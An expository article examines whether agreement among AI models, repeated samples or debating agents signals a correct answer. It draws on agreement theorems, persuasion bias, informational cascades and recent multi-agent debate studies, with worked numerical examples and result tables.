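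The number of possible answers also matters. In all six of Ding's comparisons, self-consistency predicted correctness better on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on four-option GPQA questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from the same model to the same question matched. In two sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning switched on or off, the rate was 59% to 77% on multiple-choice benchmarks and 10% to 59% on open-ended mathematics. AIME's many possible answers help explain why the models in Liu's panel seldom gave the same wrong answer on AIME 2025, and so why the panel was right whenever it was unanimous even though it scored only 43%.

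Althoubi also found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. On AIME, for example, the larger model's matching rate rose from about 10% to 19%. But with reasoning, the average share of questions on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. A model that reasons is therefore wrong less often, but comparing its repeated answers is less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

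When a question has only a few answer options, the chance that a unanimous answer is right depends heavily on the model's accuracy. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, 100 of its 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On expert-level medical questions, 79.0% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

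Very accurate models nearly always repeat their answer when asked the same question again, so this consistency is little help in identifying which answers are wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed 2 of 77 questions on an official law school admission test and gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. More recent models still repeat some of their errors on harder material. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested three language models twelve times on each of 93 legal-document items. When a model gave the same answer all twelve times, it was right 86% to 92% of the time.

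The type of task also matters, because models can interpret the material in the same way. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify how students went wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with each other more than two human raters had before discussing their differences, but each model agreed less with the humans' final labels. The models' majority label matched those labels no better than the best single model did. These categories depend on judgment, so the models may have agreed partly because they read the dialogue similarly to each other but differently from the humans.

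AI systems can overlook the same thing in a medical image as well as interpret it the same way. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on unusual patient cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture, and in another case six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery. Agreement on a correct answer could also hide mistakes. In one multiple-choice case, all seven chose the right option, but three had misread the image.

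## Does theory say that reasoners who talk until they agree will be right?

The user with the vial let the two chatbots read each other's replies until they agreed. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied this kind of exchange since the 1970s. They usually start with ideal reasoners, who apply Bayes' rule without error. Under fairly simple conditions, such reasoners must eventually agree, but they can agree on a false answer, or even agree while overlooking evidence that they hold between them.

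### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Having the same prior means they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information, so any difference comes from what each has seen. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by saying them aloud.

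Suppose Ann and Ben have a coin of unknown bias, and they consider every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads, so she gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while Ben gets tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. They get there by combining the evidence from both tosses, not by averaging their numbers. If both had got heads, both would have started at 2/3 and moved to 3/4 after comparing numbers, because each would then know of two heads.

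Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's own counterexample, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Ann and Ben how likely it is to be either the 1 or the 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ann knows Ben's probability, because he would say 1/3 for either low card. Ben knows Ann's, because she would start at 1/2 whatever the card. But Ben can't rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Ann wouldn't know whether he was at 1/3 or at 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

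Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that announcing probabilities in turn always closes such a gap in a finite number of steps if each person could have learned only finitely many things. In the card game, Ben announces 1/3, and Ann learns from this that the card isn't the 4. She repeats 1/2. If the card had been the 3, she would now have said 0, so Ben learns that it isn't the 3 either and moves to 1/2.

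Ann's repeated answer is evidence only because she would have changed it if the card had been different. If a chatbot would repeat "28 days" after any objection, even a sound one, then its repeating the answer provides no such evidence.

A conversation can also look settled before it is. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they describe two people who each say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. They also prove that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could begin a conversation between ideal reasoners, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who claims certainty. The numbers alone therefore can't show that the speakers are reasoning badly.

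### Agreeing at once and learning nothing

Ann and Ben now each toss a fair coin, hidden from the other, and someone asks them how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 1/2. They agree at once, and their agreement is common knowledge. Neither has learned anything from the other's answer, which would have been 1/2 however the other's coin had landed. Yet their combined information settles the question, and Ben would know whether the coins match if Ann told him how hers landed.

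Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use this example to distinguish whether people will agree from whether their agreement will reflect all the evidence they hold. The "false consensus" of their title is agreement that leaves out some of that evidence, which is a broader idea than agreement on a wrong answer. Ideal reasoners also reach approximate agreement quickly. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, describe a proof by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the amount of communication needed depends on how closely the reasoners must agree, but not on how much each of them knows. The proof does not establish what they will agree on.

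Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call cases like the two coins rare. If each coin landed heads 51% of the time, Ann would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so Ben could work out her coin from her number. But he could do this only if he knew the exact bias and she reported her probability to the nearest percentage point. If she said "about half", he would learn nothing. Such cases are rare only for people who state and interpret probabilities precisely.

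An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example closer to the case of two chatbots that may have read the same page. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. It is tossed twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, picked at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Once they compare numbers, both move to about 94%. But the right figure is 90% if they saw the same toss and about 99% if they saw different ones. They could find out which by asking each other which toss they saw, but not by repeating 94% to each other.

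Kong and Schoenebeck proved that agreement does reflect all the evidence if people's evidence is independent once the truth is known, like the reports of the witnesses who separately named Smith. When such people nearly agree, each one's undisclosed evidence would add little to what the others know. Under this condition, pieces of evidence are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, so all the undisclosed evidence combined would add little too. The coins don't meet the condition, because each is worthless alone but the two together are decisive. Frongillo and colleagues proved a similar result for evidence with diminishing returns, where learning what Ann saw is worth less to someone who already knows what Ben saw.

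"Accuracy" in the title of their paper means closeness to the estimate that the pooled evidence supports, which may be far from the truth. Their extreme example of diminishing returns is two people with identical evidence. Two models that learned a storage time from the same outdated leaflet are in this position. Their shared answer matches what their pooled evidence supports, but it is wrong because the leaflet is wrong.

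### Counting the same evidence twice

Real reasoners may not notice that they share a source. Suppose Ann and Ben have read the same misleading article, which favours a false answer by 4 to 1, and neither has any other evidence. Given what they know, the odds should stay at 4 to 1 however long they talk. But if each treats the other's opinion as new evidence, each multiplies 4 by 4 and gets 16 to 1. In the next round, each hears the other's new odds and multiplies 16 by 16, which gives 256 to 1.

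| Rounds of exchange | Odds if each counts the other's view as new | Correct odds if they read the same article | Correct odds if they had separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 256 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 65,536 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Ann and Ben make two different mistakes in the table. They first move to odds of 16 to 1 because they don't notice that their evidence comes from the same source. Those odds would have been right if their evidence were independent. They then move to 256 to 1, which would be wrong even with independent evidence, because Ben's 16 to 1 already includes the opinion Ann gave him in the previous round. After two rounds they are 99.6% sure of a false answer that their evidence makes 80% likely.

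Double counting can also turn a disagreement into near-certainty. If Ann's evidence favours an answer by 4 to 1 and Ben's separate evidence counts against it by 2 to 1, the correct combined odds are 2 to 1 in favour, which they reach after one round. If each then keeps multiplying their own odds by the other's, they reach 4 to 1 after the second round, 16 to 1 after the third and 256 to 1 after the fourth.

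*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this kind of failure persuasion bias. People subject to it "fail to account for possible repetition in the information they receive". In the paper's model, people exchange numerical estimates instead of odds, and the bias mainly affects whose opinion prevails. Someone with many listeners gains more influence than the accuracy of their information justifies, because the group hears their opinion again from several people.

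Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested this on groups of four people. Each person received a noisy hint about a hidden number, and the group then exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds. Everyone knew who could send estimates to whom. In one network, each person exchanged estimates with two neighbours, and the theory predicts that all four hints will count equally. In another, one person could send estimates to all three others and another to only one. The hints were equally good, but persuasion bias should give the first person's hint 38% of the weight in the final consensus and the second person's 7%. The actual weights moved towards these predictions and, with practice, came close to them. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the people who listened to the most others had the most influence,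 but when Brandts and colleagues used the same network, their results again fitted persuasion bias.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

The model behind these predictions comes largely from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's, and the weights never change. For two people, A and B, the rule is

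A's new estimate = (1 − a) × A's estimate + a × B's estimate

B's new estimate = (1 − b) × B's estimate + b × A's estimate

Here a is how far A moves towards B in each round, as a share of the gap between them, and b is how far B moves towards A. Suppose A starts by saying that the vial keeps for 28 days and B says 14. A moves 10% of the way in each round and B moves 30%. After one round they are at 26.6 and 18.2 days, and the gap keeps shrinking by 40% a round. The quantity bA + aB stays the same throughout, so they must converge on

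consensus = (b × A's first estimate + a × B's first estimate) / (a + b)

This comes to 24.5 days. A's first estimate gets three-quarters of the weight because A revises its estimates less than B does, and the result would be the same if the correct answer were 14 days.

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) explains when averaging produces a consensus and when that consensus is true. To reach a consensus, everyone must be able to influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and the group must not fall into a cycle. For example, if A and B each adopt the other's estimate completely, they swap 28 and 14 forever. A connected group avoids such cycles if at least one person gives some weight to their own estimate. The group then converges on an average of the first estimates, weighted by each person's influence.

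Reaching the truth requires much more than reaching agreement. Golub and Jackson assume that each first estimate equals the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. Under that assumption, a group converges on the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Two people can't meet this condition, because one of them always has at least half of the influence. Shared errors violate the assumption about first estimates. If every estimate starts ten days too high, every weighted average of them is also ten days too high, however many people take part.

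How quickly a group agrees doesn't indicate whether it is right. If everyone listens to only one person, they all adopt that person's initial belief after one round. The group's average belief never changes if everyone has equal influence, and a related "martingale" result for AI debate implies that talking alone doesn't raise the expected belief in the right answer.

### Following those who spoke first

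People can also have sensible reasons to ignore good evidence. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied people who decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what the earlier people decided, but not why. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

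Suppose that yes and no start out equally likely, that people answer in turn, and that each person's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. The first person follows her evidence. The second gives the same answer if his evidence agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If the first person says yes, the odds of yes being right become 4 to 1. If the second also says yes, the odds rise only by a factor of 1.5, to 6 to 1, because he would say yes 90% of the time if yes is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. If the third person's evidence points to no, it divides those odds by 4, but they still favour yes by 1.5 to 1. She therefore says yes whatever her evidence is. The fourth person learns nothing from her answer, so he and everyone after him also say yes whatever their own evidence is.

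A hundred people in a row could say yes, and an observer who understood the process should still put the odds at 6 to 1, or about 86%. If each person's evidence is right with probability p, a long line of people settles on the right answer with probability

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

This is about 75% when p is 70% and 86% when p is 80%. If people could see one another's evidence as well as their decisions, a long enough run of evidence for no would reverse the trend, and a large group would almost certainly end up right. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a small amount of new public information can overturn a cascade, because cascades rest on so little evidence.

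Two reasoners are enough for a cascade if one is more accurate than the other. Suppose A is right 80% of the time and B 70%, with independent errors. If A says yes and B's own evidence points to no, the odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of yes, so B should agree with A. B will therefore agree every time, and the agreement adds nothing to A's 80%. If B had also answered yes before seeing A's reply, the odds would have been about 9.3 to 1, or 90%. Deferring gives B the best chance of being right, but its agreement then no longer shows which answer its own evidence supported.

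### What talking can add

Discussion can bring out evidence that only one side has. It works best when people share what they saw as well as what they concluded, as the two coins and the two tosses show. If one chatbot cites a label revised last year for its answer of 28 days, and the other cites a leaflet ten years older for its answer of 14, the user learns why they disagree and which source to check. If both cite the same leaflet, the user learns that both answers rest on a single piece of evidence.

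Discussion can also expose mistakes in reasoning. The theorems about ideal reasoners leave this out, because ideal reasoners have already drawn every conclusion their evidence supports. Aumann recognised that real people haven't, and suggested that they may keep disagreeing because each suspects the other of systematic errors in working out probabilities. A flaw can be hard to find but easy to recognise once someone points it out. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment who forgot one geometric case could have fixed their programs without new data if someone had mentioned that case.

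How much this helps depends on whether true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Suppose again that two systems are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions, make errors independently and disagree on 32. If the more insistent system wins regardless of the truth, they still end up with 80 right answers, as they did with a coin toss. If the mistaken system switches to the right answer on 24 of the 32 and the correct one switches to the wrong answer on the other 8, they end up with 88. In both cases they finish in agreement on all 100 questions, and the 4 that both got wrong at the start stay wrong unless one of them finds a flaw in the shared answer.

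## Do rounds of mutual critique make answers more accurate?

The first experiments suggested that mutual critique makes answers more accurate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) found that debate among copies of a model gave more accurate answers than a single copy, and the technique became popular. But a vote among several copies also tends to beat a single copy, even if the copies never communicate. To find out what the discussion adds, researchers have to compare the answers after debate with a vote on the opening answers.

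### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and human preferences between chatbot replies. In the main version, five copies of a small model first answered alone. In each round of debate, every copy read all five latest responses, including its own, and answered again. The debate's result was the most common answer in the last round, and the vote's result was the most common opening answer.

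| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With both models, two rounds of debate beat a single copy, but the vote beat the debate, and further rounds lowered accuracy.

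The averages somewhat overstate voting's advantage. Qwen's vote got 99 of the 100 arithmetic questions right and its two-round debate only 76, but on the other six benchmarks the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is left out. Choi and colleagues also tested three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, where debate and voting were never more than about 1.5 points apart. Discussion among copies therefore didn't reliably improve on the vote and took more computation, but it didn't always reduce accuracy either.

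The early results in favour of debate may be partly due to how researchers marked the answers, because a marking program can fail to find a correct final answer in a response. When Choi and colleagues used the program from Du's study on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told the copies to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

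Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model of an agent. The agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. To reply, it picks an answer at random with those probabilities. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, three of the five will give the right answer. If exactly three do, every agent's counts become 6 and 4, and its belief stays at 60%. If all five do, the counts become 8 and 2, and belief rises to 80%. If only one does, the counts become 4 and 6, and belief falls to 40%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, belief remains 60%.

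The same is true for any starting belief p, total count S and number of agents N. The agents add Np to the right answer's count on average, and always add N to the total, so

expected new belief = (Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p

Since this holds in every round, the expected belief after any number of rounds equals the belief at the start. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A particular debate can still end far from where it began, in either direction. The first few answers have the most influence on where it ends, because each later answer is added to a larger total.

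A majority vote can be less accurate after a discussion than before it, even though the average belief stays the same. In the example, the majority of the five opening answers is right about 68.3% of the time. One exchange moves all five beliefs up or down together. Because the agents' errors are then correlated, the majority of the new answers is right about 66.7% of the time. An exchange can also make a group more unanimous about a wrong answer.

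The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it receives answers from. Identical agents meet this condition if they all receive one another's answers, but two different models usually don't. Suppose A starts with counts of 4 for the correct answer and 1 against, for a belief of 80%, and B starts with 2 for and 3 against, for a belief of 40%. After one exchange, A's expected belief is about 74% and B's is about 46%. Their average is still 60%, but a researcher who measured only B would conclude that the debate had helped.

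A more important assumption is that agents use only one another's answers, not the reasoning behind them. If one agent replies only "28 days" and another quotes the revised label and explains how everyone else misread it, each adds one to the count for 28. No agent in the model can find a flaw in an argument or recognise a good one. The theorem therefore shows that copies gain nothing on average by counting one another's answers, but it leaves open whether they gain from one another's reasoning.

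Choi and colleagues checked the theorem by tracking the average accuracy of the five copies from round to round. For Qwen, it was nearly constant on most benchmarks, but on formal logic it fell from 49% in round 1 to 40% in round 5. These figures seem to begin after the first exchange, and much of the loss in accuracy may have happened during that exchange. On arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen working alone got 81% of the questions right, while the five copies averaged only 54% in round 1.

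### Answers that change without any criticism

A second try can improve an answer even without criticism. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured this effect with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where the copies had disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate tests, each time starting from its first answer. In one test it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

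| Test | Copies that changed their answer | Accuracy of single copies on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Saw the others' answers | 46.8% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed although the copies had seen nothing new. Reconsidering alone produced more than half of the improvement in individual copies and all of the improvement in the majority vote. Individual copies can improve without changing the majority answer if, for example, dissenters join a majority that was already right. The full exchange got 107 majority answers right that reconsidering alone got wrong, but it also got 107 wrong that reconsidering alone got right. The two methods therefore had the same score, though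 the full exchange used 57% more tokens.

Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers without any criticism. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

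Other copies could help only if at least one of them was right. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote the answers of four peers themselves to control how many were correct. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Among the copies that were wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no correct peer in the real exchanges, and only 11% had a majority of correct peers.

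Copies were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse, even after the researchers adjusted for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. When copies saw only their peers' answers, about 33% of those that were wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer, while 24% of those that were right switched to a wrong one. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. Seeing the reasoning made copies switch more often in both directions, but the gap stayed at 8 or 9 percentage points. GPT-4o could apparently recognise some right answers when it saw them, but the arguments didn't noticeably help it tell right from wrong.

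Arguments also made wrong answers more persuasive. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it saw no argument and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. With the same materials, the rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but they show that models respond to the content of an argument, contrary to the theorem's assumption, and that this can lead them to wrong answers.

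### Groups with weaker members

In a group of different models, a better model has more correct answers that it could pass on to the others or abandon during the debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after the debate, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeating every test five times. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for four of the ten groups.

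| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

All ten groups scored lower on CommonsenseQA after the debate, and seven scored lower on MMLU. On GSM8K, six scored higher. With so few questions, changes of a point or two could easily be chance, but the larger drops are less likely to be. The group of one Llama and two Mistrals scored 28% on MMLU after the debate, while a single Mistral scored 34%.

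Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than the reverse. They suggest that training on human ratings has made models too ready to agree, but they didn't test this explanation. Their results don't support a simple rule against mixing strong and weak models, because the group with one of each gained 5.6 points on MMLU, more than any other group.

### Two reasoning models argue to a conclusion

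Two systems can't settle a disagreement by voting, so a user with two chatbots needs to know whether having them argue leads to the correct answer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. The models answered questions from CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. The hardest are counterfactual, such as whether a student who drank coffee before an exam would have scored lower without it.

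One model, picked at random, answered first. The other read its answer and a short rationale, looked for flaws, and gave its own answer. If the two agreed, the debate ended. If they didn't, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and if it defended it, the second model gave the final reply. Unlike some other forms of debate, this one had no judge to pick a winner. Each row of the table appears to cover the debates that the named model opened.

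| First to answer | All questions, opening answer | All questions, final answer | Counterfactual questions, opening answer | Counterfactual questions, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 87.5% | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 | 84.2% | 89.4% | 71.5% | 80.4% |

Some of DeepSeek's improvement comes from having a better partner, since Qwen alone scored 84.2%. But the final answers were right about 88.4% of the time across both rows, roughly 4 points more than Qwen's own. In the example of A and B, who only counted answers, the weaker agent became more accurate and the stronger one less accurate. Here the final answers were more accurate than either model's opening answers, so the models must have done more than count answers.

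When the models disagreed, debate corrected wrong opening answers far more often than it made right ones wrong. It corrected 577 opening answers that the first model had given with a stated confidence above 90%. DeepSeek conceded more readily than Qwen, which was better at defending its correct answers. Only 148 debates ended without agreement.

If the second model agreed at once, the opening answer became final. Vamosi and Forkert don't report how often such answers were wrong, but a range can be worked out from their other figures. On the counterfactual questions, about 30% of opening answers were wrong, but the second model disputed only about 25% of all opening answers, so it must have accepted a wrong answer on at least 5% of these questions. The share could be as high as 20%, the final error rate.

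The main results don't include a test in which each model reconsidered alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on having a partner. GPT-4o became more accurate on disputed questions without one. DeepSeek also gave Qwen little information, since 23% of its replies during debates were no longer than 100 characters, and some were just "yes" or "no". But even a bare "no" identifies which of the first model's answers need a second look, which reconsidering alone doesn't do.

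The two models are also related. The DeepSeek version began as Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, and was then trained on the written reasoning of a much larger DeepSeek model. Vamosi and Forkert didn't test a less closely related pair.

### Giving right answers an advantage

Debate can reliably beat a vote only if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. To estimate how much this could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop each copy from changing its answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. They then tried two methods that don't need a key, in which copies kept or adopted the previous round's majority answer. After two rounds, both scored about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the vote.

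One way to help a debate reach the right answer is to make it more likely that at least one opening answer is correct. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers from a small model and began the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct opening answer from 79% to 91%.

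The proof that variety helps assumes that a debate with more distinct opening answers is never less likely to succeed, which can be false. Suppose the right answer is 28 days, and ten samples contain eight answers of 28, one of 14 and one of 7. If five are selected to include all three answers, only three of them are 28, so the right answer's share falls from 80% to 60%. The measured results were also mixed. With varied opening answers, Qwen's debate scored 83.6% on CommonsenseQA, against 80.8% for an ordinary vote, but on the full MMLU benchmark it scored 74.3%, against 76.4% for the vote.

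Agents can also give more weight to confident answers. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and three of them answer correctly. If every answer adds one to the count, belief in the right answer stays at 60%. If agents instead add each answer's confidence, which is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.4 for the wrong ones, the counts become 5.4 and 2.8, and belief rises to about 66%. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting raises belief in the right answer on average, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be right.

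Models don't automatically meet that condition. In the debates between Qwen3 and DeepSeek, they were generally as confident when wrong as when right, yet each was more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their models with a reward for stating high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and for using other agents' confidence to reach the right answer.

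On GPQA, which was not part of the training, debate with varied opening answers and stated confidence beat an ordinary vote by 36.1% to 33.5% for Qwen and by 35.2% to 29.0% for Llama. Most of this gain didn't depend on confidence, since models trained only to pick the best answer from a varied set scored 35.3% and 35.0%. Confidence made a clearer difference on some benchmarks that were part of the training, such as CommonsenseQA, where it raised Qwen's score from 77.6% to 82.8%.

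The most direct remedy is to make models better critics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the counting model so that an agent also adds counts based on its own judgment of the arguments. If this critique is worth m counts in total, its advantage δ is the number it gives the right answer on average, minus the number mp that the agent's current belief would give. Under the same conditions as before, and if all agents' answers have equal weight,

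expected new belief = p + δ / (S + m + N)

In the earlier example, S and N are both 5 and p is 60%. If the critique is also worth 5 counts and gives 4 of them to the right answer, δ is 4 − 3 = 1, and belief rises by 1/15, to about 67%. If it gives the right answer only 2 counts, δ is −1 and belief falls by 1/15. S grows with every round, so critique of the same quality changes belief less each time. The agents also read increasingly similar material, and their errors become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often helps for a round or two and then makes the group's vote worse.

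To improve critique, researchers had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, then showed it two of them, usually with different answers. They asked the model to consider both and give a final answer, and rewarded it if that answer was correct. They also rewarded it for solving problems alone, which was the only training the comparison model received. Five copies of each model then voted, exchanged solutions once and voted again.

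| Training of Qwen3-8B | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems alone | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 points |
| Solving alone and judging pairs of solutions | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 points |

These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, two of which are small AIME sets. On MATH-500, the largest of the four, debate added only 0.2 points even after the new training. Voting over many separate solutions from the newly trained model (32 per problem on three of the benchmarks and 4 on MATH-500) averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% after debate, although it usually required more solutions than the ten in a debate. Training therefore seems able to make critique useful, but these results don't show that critique is the best use of the extra computation.

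Debate could still be worthwhile if systems used it only when an answer was doubtful. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) starts from two theorems that seem to conflict but describe different situations. The martingale result applies when all agents are alike and only count answers, so nothing favours the truth. The other theorem, by Hu and colleagues (2025), gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. These include at least one agent starting with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. That response can spread if the other agents can recognise that it is better.

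In one method, an agent answers first and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer suggest that it is unsure. On MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when every token had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when at least one token had a probability below 50%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% on MATH-500 with this selective method, compared with 86.4% for a vote over seven samples and 74.8% for an ordinary debate among three agents. The method used about 1,100 tokens per question, while the ordinary debate used 11,800. On the hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini did better with ordinary debate (86.4%) than with the vote (84.7%), but the selective method scored 86.6% with less than a tenth of the debate's tokens.

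## Is agreement reached after critique better evidence than agreement before it?

An exchange can make answers more accurate and still make agreement weaker evidence. In the earlier example with 100 yes/no questions, the exchange raised accuracy from 80% to 88%. But the systems then agreed on every question, so the share of agreed answers that were right fell from 94% to 88%, and the user could no longer tell which 32 questions the systems had first disagreed on.

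### Medical agents before and after a consultation

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on four-option medical exam questions. A model chose three specialist roles suited to the question, and three copies of the model played them. Each specialist analysed the question alone and voted. The model then condensed the three analyses into a report of three to five sentences. Each specialist read the report and the opening of its own analysis, then voted again. In a final call, the model combined the revised positions into one answer.

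The table shows the votes before and after the specialists read the report. The 1,272 English questions are from the United States medical licensing exam, and the 2,000 Vietnamese questions are from the VM14K benchmark.

| Model and language | Unanimous votes | Unanimous answers that were right | Questions with a unanimous wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, English | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 8.2% → 15.0% |
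| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 11.2% → 24.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 72.3% → 94.9% | 79.8% → 72.7% | 14.6% → 25.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 79.4% → 90.8% | 76.0% → 71.7% | 19.1% → 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 40.6% → 65.1% | 64.3% → 53.7% | 14.5% → 30.1% |

In all six tests, the specialists agreed more often after the consultation, but their unanimous answers were less reliable than before it. The overall accuracy of the final answers was always within 1.2 percentage points of that of a majority vote on the opening answers.

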